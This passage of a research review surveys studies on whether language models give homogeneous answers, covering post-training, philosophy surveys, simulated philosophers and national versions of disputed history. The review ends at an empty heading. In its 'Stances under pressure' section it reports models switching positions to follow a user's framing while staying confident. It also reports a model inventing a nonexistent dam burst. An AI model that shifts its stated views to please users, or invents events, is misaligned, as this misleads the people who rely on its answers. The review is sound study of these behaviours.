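Models may resemble one another because they learned from much of the same text. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, since many developers keep their training data secret. *Artificial Hivemind* lists shared data and training on other models' output as possible explanations but tests neither. The river metaphor is at least as old as Heraclitus, so any model trained on human writing would probably favour it. This fits Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that such preferences form in pre-training.

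The political arguments fit this explanation too. In the *New York Times* debates, 77% of the models' main arguments substantially overlapped with one that a human writer had made, so the models were mostly repeating common human arguments.

#### Post-training that rewards typical answers

The evidence on post-training is more direct, because researchers can compare an open model before and after it. Karouzos and colleagues did this with Olmo 3 and found that its answers became less varied. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined which ideas disappear. They gave eight families of open models 64 versions of a question about how to solve or adapt to climate change, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

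The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for a large post-trained model as for a smaller model that had only been pre-trained. Post-trained models were less likely to mention social and political change, alternative economic systems or nuclear power. Commercial models mentioned nuclear power more often but left out the social and economic options even more consistently. On poverty and homelessness, post-training shifted answers towards universal basic income and retraining and away from reforms to pensions and landlord practices.

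Some of this narrowing may just come from models following instructions better. Many of the prompts asked for the best solution in a single sentence. An assistant that follows instructions will name one, while a model that has only been pre-trained is more likely to ramble through several. But this does not explain why the models so often gave the same solution.

Harvard University researchers Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) found a similar effect in tasks with no best answer. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, they tested ten open models on questions that people had already answered, including which of 88 colours goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and how similar various animals and American politicians are. The models' answers were largely less varied than people's. Versions trained on human or AI preferences generally gave answers no more varied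 than those from versions without that training, and often less varied, although Gemma was an exception in some of the colour tests.

Preference training could narrow the range of a model's answers through the reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between replies and then scores new ones. Kim and colleagues gave two reward models essays with common and rare arguments from the same debate. In 66–75% of debates, the reward models favoured the common argument, whether people or language models had written the essays. Training a model to earn high scores from them would therefore push it towards common arguments. The researchers did not do this training, and some arguments may be common because they are good.

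*Artificial Hivemind* also reports that reward models often score equally good answers differently. Each answer had 25 human ratings, and reward scores tracked those ratings less closely among answers that people considered similarly good. Correlations tend to weaken when the range of ratings shrinks, so this is weaker evidence than the preference for common arguments.

#### Low-randomness sampling

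The software that picks each token can also remove unusual answers. A common setting called top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. In the earlier example of three tokens at 60%, 30% and 10%, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first two, so the third can never appear. A low temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer without removing them entirely.

Sampling is unlikely to be the main cause. The answers in *Artificial Hivemind* were repetitive at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, although the researchers also used a top-p of 0.9. When they tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a method that drops tokens far less likely than the top one, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* objects that min-p was a poor test, because the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors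 do not show that it increases variety.

Raising the temperature has limits. At a temperature of 2, the model samples from the square root of each probability, rescaled so that the total is 1. If one token has a probability of 98% and two others have 1% each, the most likely token still comes up 83% of the time. The extra randomness also affects every other word in the answer. Murthy and colleagues found that changing the temperature did not bring the models up to human levels of variety, and they note that such methods often produce incoherent text.

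### Do fewer claims mean fewer errors?

A narrower range of claims could be an improvement if the missing ones are false. Wright and colleagues did not check accuracy, so an invented claim raised a source's score for variety as much as a true one. Errors on web pages may account for part of the search engine's lead, and some of the added variety in newer models could come from invented claims.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by counting only valid answers. Its researchers asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In ten attempts the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. Across a hundred requests to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of those on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. A hundred answers could not cover the whole list, but they could have covered far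 more of it if the models had not repeated the same few names. Avoiding errors can't explain this, since the other proofs and physicists were valid answers too. Euclid's proof is still a sensible one to show first, and the narrow range matters mainly to people who would benefit from seeing another.

Nobody can settle contested questions by checking which claims are true. Kim and colleagues point out that unusual arguments are not necessarily better, and Peter and colleagues accept that models should leave some things out, such as toxic views. But the climate options that became rarer in Peter and colleagues' experiment involved social and political change, which research they cite treats as necessary alongside new technology. A model does not become more accurate by seldom mentioning such options.

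### One user, one answer

Most people presumably ask a question once and read one answer, so they don't see the variety across 200 prompts. Few people who search the web read 40 pages either. The 18.7% gap therefore does not measure how much variety one person loses by switching from Google to a chatbot.

The range of a model's answers matters more for a population than for a single reader. Suppose a model's answers blame Germany for the First World War 90% of the time and Russia the other 10%. If each reader sees one answer, two readers chosen at random will see the same verdict 82% of the time. With a model that divided its answers evenly, they would see the same verdict only half the time. The second model would leave more disagreement among its readers, though no reader could tell from a single answer which model they were using.

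A single answer can also contain several views. When the critics of *Artificial Hivemind* asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 responses offered several to choose from, and most of those responses came from five of the models. If a chatbot listed the same five explanations of the war every time, its answers would vary little between users, but each user would see more positions than a typical opinion piece presents. However, in debates with two clear sides, the models in *Argument Collapse* took a side in 91% of their essays.

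## Do models hold a narrower range of philosophical views than philosophers do?

Researchers can compare models with people more closely on philosophy than on opinion essays, because they can give a model a questionnaire that people have already answered. Some researchers ask a model for its own answers, which are close to what an ordinary user would read. Others tell it to answer as each of several hundred real people, then compare the simulated group with the real one. The two methods can give different results, because a model might defend compatibilism whenever it is asked about free will and still predict correctly which philosophers reject it.

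### Default answers

In 2026 David Freeborn, a professor at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the 2020 PhilPapers Survey to a range of models. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with one another where philosophers divide, even though companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having different outlooks. Such agreement would be unusual among philosophers, even on a question with a clear favourite. About 59% of philosophers favour compatibilism, so eight chosen at random would all favour it only about 1.5% of the time.

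The models' agreement can't be fully explained by each giving the profession's most common answer, because Freeborn also found that they disagreed with philosophers on some topics. For example, they favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, and treated reasons rather than value as the basic notion in ethics. Their answers tended to resemble those of Bayesian rationalists, who treat beliefs as probabilities to revise in light of evidence, and effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Freeborn suggests that training data and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) may be responsible.

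Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two surveys to eight models from six companies, ten times each, which shows how consistent each model's answers are. One survey has 18 items about whether the world is good, safe, enticing (worth exploring) and alive (purposeful rather than mechanical). The models scored lower on all four than the 5,171 people who had already taken it. The models' average scores also varied less than people's scores, and repeated scores from a single model varied even less. Rewording the items barely changed the results. The people were mostly English-speaking Americans who had chosen to take part, so they do not represent humanity as a whole.

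The other survey is more philosophical. Its 42 questions cover topics such as the source of morality and the nature of reality, and offer 119 positions in total. The eight models were unanimous on 53 of these positions, meaning that either all of them endorsed the position in every run or none ever did. They agreed, for example, that biology and environment both shape human nature, and that the social and political order is unjust.

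It is hard to say whether 53 is a lot. A single stray answer in 80 breaks unanimity, which makes the test strict. But positions that no model endorses also count as unanimous, so if all the models chose the same one of three options, that question would add three to the total. There are also no human results for this survey, and people might agree just as widely that biology and environment both matter. The models disagreed on some questions that divide people, including whether morality has a transcendent source. Only the DeepSeek and Qwen models, both Chinese, endorsed collectivism.

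Two runs of the same model gave different answers 13% of the time on average, while runs of two different models differed 22% of the time. Asking a second model therefore adds a little more variety than asking the first one again, but the answer will usually be the same.

Other questionnaires give mixed results. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used moral foundations theory, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from one another and from a representative human sample in which concerns they relied on, and these differences were larger among more capable models. In contrast, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found little variety in how 13 models justified their moral choices. Nearly all their explanations matched the two highest stages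 of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which are based on social contracts and universal principles. The explanations also varied much less from one dilemma to the next than people's do. Some models gave these justifications even for choices typical of lower stages. Models may therefore favour different moral concerns but justify their choices in similar ways.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the 18-item survey to Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. The pre-trained model scored within the human range on three of the four beliefs and just below it on the fourth. The post-trained model rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive, much as the other eight models did, and its answers varied less from run to run. Post-training seems to have shifted the average answer and narrowed the range. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm may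 describe the world as more dangerous, but they had only one pair of models and could not test this.

### Imitating a group of philosophers

Social scientists have begun to use simulated respondents, known as silicon samples, as a cheap substitute for people. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether such samples preserve philosophers' disagreements. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and their answers to the PhilPapers questions. They described each philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests to seven models, including a copy of Llama they had fine-tuned, and asked each model to answer as that person. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), where each step, such as from leaning towards a view to accepting it, is 0.25.

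| Source of answers | Share of answers present | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between background and view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 philosophers | 19% | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 63% | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 67% | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 0.027 | 0.89 |
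| GPT-5.1 | 49% | 0.026 | 0.93 |

The real philosophers' answers had a variance of 0.062, which is a standard deviation of about 0.25, or one step on the scale. The models' simulated groups had standard deviations between 0.16 and 0.21, roughly 65–83% of the human figure. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher.

The models did worst on some of the questions that divide philosophers most. Their average error on arguments for theism was 0.45, higher than the error of about 0.41 they would have had by ignoring the profiles and always guessing the philosophers' average answer.

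#### Specialists who think alike

The models often gave simulated specialists in a field the same view. In the full PhilPapers Survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. Among the simulated philosophers, the gap averaged 69 points.

That exaggerates a real tendency, but other links seem to arise because the specialty and the view share a word. Four models portrayed philosophers of biology as much more likely than others to accept the "biological view" of personal identity, which holds that a person survives for as long as the same living organism does. The gap averaged 43 points, whereas the full survey found no significant link. The full survey is better evidence here than Shi and Haupt's own sample, which included fewer than five philosophers of biology.

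The models exaggerate mainly in cases like these. Across about 9,000 pairings of a background with a view, the average strength of the correlation was 0.08–0.09 for the models and 0.10 for the real philosophers, although gaps in the human data probably inflate the philosophers' figure.

#### Views that come in packages

Philosophers' views on different questions are related, so that those who think the mind is physical, for example, tend to be atheists. Shi and Haupt looked for such patterns using principal component analysis, which finds groups of answers that vary together. The six strongest patterns accounted for 22% of the variation among real philosophers and 28–34% among simulated ones, so a simulated philosopher's views are easier to predict from one another. The strongest pattern among real philosophers combined questions from logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind, while GPT-4o's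 consisted mostly of questions about the mind.

Shi and Haupt fine-tuned Llama on 3,434 pairs of answers, training it to prefer a philosopher's real answer to its opposite. This moved the distribution of correlations between questions 60% closer to the human one. But the variance, already too low, fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and the model now attributed the same answer to every philosopher on 15 questions. The researchers could not tell whether they had used too little data or whether this kind of training pushes a model towards a single "correct" position.

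#### Physicists and philosophers of science

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion from similar results. They used an existing survey on scientific realism, in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. Scientific realism is the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is. Its main rival, instrumentalism, treats theories as tools for prediction. The researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo, which was released before the survey was published, to answer as each participant.

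The simulated average ratings differed from the real ones by 8 or 9 points per statement. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera emphasise this similarity and suggest that simulated people could complement real ones in research. But the standard deviation was on average 14.7 points smaller for the simulated physicists than for the real ones, and 12.2 points smaller for the philosophers. Real participants' ratings were often spread across the whole scale or clustered at one end, while the simulated ratings formed a bell-shaped curve. The simulated participants were also less realist and more consistent across statements.

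The result for philosophers is especially informative because the prompts told the model each philosopher's position in the debate, whereas they gave only career details for physicists. The model also understated the difference between the professions. Real physicists were 4.3 points more realist than real philosophers of science, but simulated physicists were only 2.3 points more realist than simulated philosophers. Models exaggerated differences between groups in Shi and Haupt's study, but this result shows that they don't always do so.

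Simulations of the general public can lose far more of the spread in views. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes, had only 23–24% of the standard deviation of human answers. On each of seven questions about ethics and one about immigration, every simulated respondent gave the same answer.

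### How much the imitation tests prove

Shi and Haupt had no human answer for 81% of the combinations of philosopher and question. The remaining answers, about 53 per question, are enough for a rough estimate of variance, but the missing data weaken the comparison of correlations. If the gaps fall at random, as the researchers assume, only about ten philosophers answered both questions in a typical pair, and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise.

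The missing answers may not be random, either. Philosophers who display an answer on a public profile probably hold firmer views than those who leave it blank, which would make the profession look more divided than it is. The models were asked every question and could answer "agnostic", as Mistral did 54% of the time.

Shi and Haupt also ran the models at a temperature of 0, so that each always produced its most likely next token. Suppose a model correctly gives philosophers with a certain profile a 60% chance of accepting a view and a 40% chance of rejecting it. At a temperature of 1, about 60% of its simulated philosophers with that profile would accept the view, but at 0 all of them would, even though the model's probabilities were right.

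Someone who made the best single guess for each philosopher from their background would still produce much less variety than the real group. By Shi and Haupt's calculation, the strongest correlation between background and view in the full survey was 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in answers. The models may even have produced more variety than the information they were given justified, because they exaggerated differences between specialists, which adds to the spread. A higher temperature would probably restore some disagreement, though it did not bring models up to human levels in Murthy and colleagues' tests.

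Someone who asks a chatbot whether people have free will gets its default answer, not a simulated philosopher of biology's, so a model's poor imitation of philosophers also doesn't show what users read. Imitation matters more when people ask what some group believes, since a caricature could mislead them about who disagrees with whom.

Persona prompting may do little to make models' answers more varied. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told models "You are a philosopher", the models' answers to the 18-item survey did not change, and few of their positions on the 42 questions did. A detailed profile can have a larger effect, but Shi and Haupt's results suggest that it may produce a stereotype.

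### Answers that list every position

Chatbots can also reply that philosophers disagree and describe each view, but many questionnaires cannot record such an answer. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) criticises forced-choice tests for registering only one side or the other. In Shi and Haupt's study, Llama sometimes replied with "combination of views", which was not among the options. The researchers counted these replies as failures, although the real survey allowed philosophers to endorse several views or write in their own. Fine-tuning increased the number of these replies from 686 to 2,312.

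A model that lists every position evenly has no default stance, so the finding that models take the same side does not apply to it. It is harder to say whether such a model still narrows opinion. Peter and colleagues argue that uniform output is a problem only when people encounter fewer points of view. By that standard, giving everyone the same list could be an improvement, since many people probably couldn't name three positions on free will.

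Someone still has to decide which views to list. A list of compatibilism, libertarianism and the denial of free will would leave out the roughly one in ten philosophers who gave other answers in the PhilPapers Survey. Giving each view equal space would make the denial of free will look as popular as compatibilism, which has more than five times as many supporters. Reporting the percentages would correct that impression, but it might encourage readers to side with the majority.

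An even list of positions, like any balanced answer, could also draw readers towards the middle if they take balance as a reason for doubt. If they instead use the list to find a position they prefer to their own, their views may become more spread out. Questionnaires given to models can't show which happens, because that depends on the readers.

### Stances under pressure

Freeborn is wary of calling the models' answers beliefs, partly because they may change with the role a model plays or when a user argues back. Several experiments support this concern. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) varied the wording of everyday moral dilemmas and collected 129,156 judgements from four models. For 38% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after superficial edits but flipped when the story was told from a different point of view. Verdicts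 were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, which are the closest to contested questions.

Training a model to be more consistent can also make it more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed a model's verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous moral scenarios before training that rewarded consistency, and on 6.6% afterwards. After the training, the model accepted the user's framing 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%.

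When a model's answers depend on the order of the options, they vary more or less by chance, which usually still lets people's opinions converge. Opinions converge more slowly if the answers follow the user's views.

Models often do follow the user. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) tested models that could search the web in 1,180 conversations, and found that even the most advanced ones changed position when the user slightly reframed a question. Temperature made no significant difference, so randomness was not the cause. One model's confidence averaged more than 85% even when it switched sides within a conversation.

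Newer models may be harder to argue out of their views. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) used structured arguments to try to make models abandon positions they had stated. Newer flagship models often kept their positions, pointing out inconsistencies and rejecting manipulative premises. But they tended to back down when the argument was philosophical and questioned whether a system is entitled to views that derive from its training. The study did not try the same arguments on people, some of whom might also have backed down.

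A model can also change its stance without following anyone. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate one another. When the researchers assigned sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models drifted towards neutrality whichever side they argued. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own characteristic level of support.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues had copies of six models talk freely in pairs for 60 messages, then repeated the surveys with the conversation still in their context. Several models had shifted in the same direction, towards moral relativism, determinism and the view that nature is conscious. If this also happens when models talk with people, users who have long conversations could get more similar answers than those who ask a single question.

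## Do models tell one version of disputed history, or several?

Most people learn history in one language, often in their own country's schools, but language models are trained on text in many languages, which contains several national versions of the same events. A model could give everyone the same version, give each user the local one, or report that accounts differ. Recent audits have found examples of all three.

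### Who invented the radio?

Italians credit the radio to Guglielmo Marconi, while Russians credit Alexander Popov and honour him on Radio Day. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 such disputes in 12 languages. Some questions were open, such as who invented the radio, while others asked the model to choose between two named rivals. The researchers asked each question five times and collected 75,896 usable answers. Another language model recorded which claimants each answer named and whether it treated the credit as disputed. A second model checked most of the answers and agreed with 98.4% of the first one's decisions about which claimants were named.

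About 60.5% of the answers left open who deserved the credit. Another 34.9% favoured one claimant but mentioned a rival or some doubt, and only 4.6% gave a single name as settled fact. That last figure is low partly because about four-fifths of the questions already named two rivals. When the question did not name two rivals, which is probably closer to what most people ask, 11.2% of answers gave one name as settled. Across both kinds of question, the rate was 23.6% for insulin and 16.2% for the liquid-fuel rocket, but only 0.8% for the radio and zero for calculus.

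The language of the question affected which names appeared. Models named Popov in 85% of their Russian answers about the radio but in only 48% of those in other languages. They named Marconi almost every time, whatever the language.

| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
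| Marconi | Radio | Italian | 100% | 98% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Gutenberg | Movable-type printing | German | 81% | 76% |
| Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% |
| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
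| Banting | Insulin | English | 99% | 100% |

The percentages depend on which rivals the questions named. Gutenberg probably trails Bi Sheng because some questions offered a choice only between Bi Sheng and a Korean claimant, Choe Yun-ui. But the researchers asked the same questions in every language, so the differences between languages are more reliable than the percentages.

Most of the famous claimants appear in models' answers in every language, while many of the lesser-known ones appear more often in answers in their own language. Models named Bi Sheng in 79% of answers outside Chinese, so Guey and colleagues' conclusion that people reliably hear of the less powerful claimants only when they ask in the right language is too strong. Some claimants appeared no more often in their own language, including Nicolae Paulescu, whom Romanians credit with insulin, and Carl Scheele, Sweden's claimant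 to the discovery of oxygen.

Popov is the extreme case. Across all claimants, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the chance that models mentioned them by about 6 percentage points. Some of the smaller gains may mean little, because a gain also appeared in the control case, magnetic resonance imaging. Its three main claimants are all associated with English, so no national versions should compete, yet models named each of them 2–4 points more often in English than in other languages.

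#### How this could affect opinion

This pattern could narrow the historical record worldwide while preserving differences between national versions. Readers everywhere see the same famous names, and Popov's claim is less visible outside Russia. Russian readers still see it, so they continue to get a different account from readers elsewhere.

A model can give two countries different accounts of a dispute and still bring their opinions closer together, if its accounts differ less than their opinions did. Suppose the countries' average views are 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the model answers 4 in the first country's language and 6 in the second's, and people move halfway towards the answer they read, the gap between the countries shrinks from 4 points to 3. The gap grows only if the model's answers are further apart than the two populations already were.

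Guey and colleagues did not measure what people in each country believe, or what they would have read if they hadn't asked a chatbot. Other sources can differ more sharply by language. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, which Wallachia, now part of Romania, fought against Hungary in 1330. Of the 119 sources cited, only two appeared in more than one edition. About 91% of the citations in the Romanian article supported the Romanian version of events, while the Hungarian article cited the two sides about equally. If a Russian student's textbook credits Popov alone with inventing radio, a chatbot that also names Marconi would bring the student closer to the version told abroad.

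A model can also reduce conflicting accounts to one version when it summarises them. Creanga and colleagues gave a model conflicting Romanian and Turkish claims about Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman camp in 1462. When they asked only for a summary, the model often chose one side, for example on whether the attack had succeeded. Another model rated the summary's neutrality at 0.47 out of 1. The rating rose to 1 when the researchers told the model to keep the disagreement and say who claims what. The test covered only one event, and a language model did the grading, but an ordinary user is more likely to ask for a summary than for a list of disagreements.

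### Wars and borders

Who invented the radio is a fairly harmless dispute, but *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) examines a current war. GPT, Claude and Gemini models rated their agreement with ten pairs of statements about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in 112 languages. One pair contrasts the claim that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war with the claim that Russia's expansionist foreign policy does. Chupilkin subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a score that can range from −100 (complete agreement with Ukraine's side) to 100 (complete agreement with Russia's).

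The models' answers leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages, but by different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The weakest lean, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The gap between Russian and Ukrainian was about 25 points on a 200-point scale, and the publics of two countries at war presumably differ by more than that. If both publics gave the models' answers the same weight, their views would move closer together, and Russian opinion would move towards Ukraine's. But many Russians might ignore the answers.

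The scores also leaned less towards Ukraine in the languages of countries where more people view Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). Translation may explain part of the variation. Chupilkin generated and checked the translations automatically, and a model that handles Sango poorly may give a statement a middling rating, which would pull the score towards zero and look like sympathy for Russia. This explanation is much less plausible for Mandarin or Russian, which are common in training data.

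Language matters for older territorial disputes too. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested 13 models on 14 statements about Romania's past in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models nearly always agreed, in every language, that Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust. They were more divided over Transylvania, which passed from Hungary to Romania after the First World War. On whether its population was mostly Romanian in 1918, answers in Hungarian scored 0.38 for agreement with the overall consensus, where 1 means full agreement. Answers in Russian scored 0.15 on the claim that the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to public welfare were "irrefutable", although a word that strong may not translate exactly.

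The models were also inconsistent within a single language. Cocu and colleagues asked each yes-or-no question four times, at a temperature of 1. All four answers matched in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. In the remaining cases, two people who asked the same question in the same language could have received opposite answers. When the researchers asked for a rating from 1 to 10, some models gave low ratings to statements they had accepted, or high ratings to statements they had rejected. A forced yes or no may therefore exaggerate how firmly a model takes a side.

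*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Only two, both from OpenAI, got perfect scores in both languages. All the Chinese-made models failed, and several Western models scored worse in Chinese than in English. The test treats one position on sovereignty as correct, so a low score may reflect a different political position as well as a factual mistake.

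#### Choosing between national accounts

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave models two national accounts of the same event and asked which was correct. The models could also answer that both were equally correct or both wrong. The 109 events involved pairs of countries from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China, and included the First Opium War and the Korean War.

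GPT-4o mini chose the American account over the Chinese one 81% of the time, and over the Soviet one 76% of the time. GigaChat, made by the Russian bank Sber, also chose the American account over the Soviet one 64% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick, from the American company Meta, rated both accounts equally correct more than half the time for four of the six pairs of countries. A lean towards the American account was therefore common but not universal, and it was not limited to American models.

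Part of the lean came from the country names. When the researchers gave each account the other country's label, so that the Chinese account of an event appeared as the American one, Llama rejected both accounts 76% of the time, up from 5% in the original test. Telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot had an even larger effect, with all four choosing the Chinese account at least 93% of the time. Telling them to be unbiased changed little.

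The comparison between the United States and China rests on only 14 events, which the researchers presented to each model three times. Language models also helped write some of the accounts, so one side's case may have been better written than the other's.

### Where the differences come from

A model's answers also depend on who made it. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how favourable the writer seemed towards the person. The first step resembles ordinary use because the researchers asked for information about the person, not for an opinion.

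The contrasts were largest when both the language and the maker's country differed. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive values, and Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty.

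The study found more variety among models than the philosophy questionnaires did, but its method tends to highlight differences. Many of its comparisons subtract the average rating, which shows each group of models' relative preferences but hides how much they agree overall. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from the grading. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter at scale. The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, but it tested models from 2024 or earlier.

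The same model can give different answers in different languages because its training text differs between them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced one source of this difference by comparing an open training dataset with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 1.6% of the Chinese documents in the dataset shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of this material in place.

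Waight and colleagues then gave an open model, Llama 2, extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were, almost 80% of the time, more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. In a separate comparison of 37 countries, commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That is only a correlation, but the training experiment makes a causal explanation more plausible. The tests of commercial models ran in 2023 and 2024, and one of the researchers, Solomon Messing, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

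Bladon's *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training instead, with the language of the prompt amplifying it. The two explanations are compatible, because post-training could change how strongly a model expresses a slant it learned earlier.

For inventors, Guey and colleagues counted the stamps, statues, national holidays and other markers that commemorate each claimant in their own country. Claimants with more of these markers tended to gain more in their own language. But Choe Yun-ui gained 11 points in Korean and the Swiss mathematician Jost Bürgi gained 9 in German, though neither had any markers. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language did not explain the gains either. The cause may be the wider body of books, news and websites in each language, which the researchers could not measure.

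### Interpretation or falsehood?

Some differences between national versions are legitimate and others are errors. A model could reasonably emphasise different arguments in different languages about whether the Treaty of Trianon, which confirmed Hungary's loss of Transylvania, was an injustice to Hungarians, because that is a matter of judgement. But whether most people in Transylvania were Romanian in 1918 is a question for census records, so if the answer changes with the language, at least one answer is wrong. Cocu and colleagues included both statements in their test, so their results combine differences of opinion with mistakes.

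Creanga and colleagues distinguish disagreements about judgement from disagreements about fact. If two sources disagree about whether a war was justified, they want a model to present both views. If one source reports 15,000 casualties and the other 1,500, they want the model to report the discrepancy without implying that both numbers are equally credible. Omission is harder to classify, because an article can leave readers misinformed even if every sentence in it is true. They found that Russian Wikipedia said almost nothing for two decades about Soviet deportations from Bessarabia, a region that the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940.

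The studies draw the line in different places.

| Study | How it separates interpretation from falsehood |
|---|---|
| Guey and colleagues | Includes only disputes documented in peer-reviewed work, and records who gets a mention, not who deserves the credit |
| Cocu and colleagues | Consulted a medievalist to choose statements that are debated but answerable |
| Salnikov and colleagues | Lets the model call both accounts right or both wrong, with no answer key |
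| Chupilkin | Labels each statement by the side it supports, whether or not it is true |
| Buyl and colleagues | Draws no line, and declines to call any model neutral or biased |
| *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* | Scores one political position as correct |
| Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* | Pairs a factual account of each event with a distorted one |

As a result, the same answer can pass one test and fail another. For Guey and colleagues, an answer acknowledges a dispute most fully when it presents the rival claims as open. Ortu and colleagues count equal treatment of their two accounts as a type of error, "false balance". Both approaches are reasonable for the questions they were designed for, because balance is appropriate in a debate over who invented the radio but not when one side denies a massacre.

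#### Softened history

Ortu and colleagues built HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 events in 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote a factual account, based on mainstream scholarship, and a "revisionist" one, based on distortions that governments or ideological movements have promoted. They asked five small and mid-sized models to write about every event in 11 formats, including textbook passages, museum labels and social media posts. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

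When the request was neutral, the share of answers that failed that test ranged from 10.6% for Grok 3 mini to 31.6% for Mistral 7B. Few of the failing answers presented the distorted account as true, and even Mistral did so in only about 1% of all its answers. More often, the answer left out or softened the worst facts, or treated both accounts as equally valid. Calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" would count as softening. The failure rate was highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and lowest for fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages. The formats may explain some of this difference, since a debate is supposed to include both sides and a short post has little room for detail.

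Some failures may be fabrication rather than revisionism. In one example, the researchers asked for a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, meaning the explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym. The model described the bursting of a dam that never existed. The request did not name the accident, so the model may have invented one.

No professional historians helped to compile the dataset, and seven countries account for 84% of the events. The judges' majority verdict matched that of five human raters in 86% of a sample of 30 answers, a small check for a dataset of this size. A test based on mainstream scholarship can also penalise a historian who is ahead of the field. A 1950s benchmark, for example, might have marked Fritz Fischer's later argument about the First World War as a distortion.

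#### When the user asks for the distorted version

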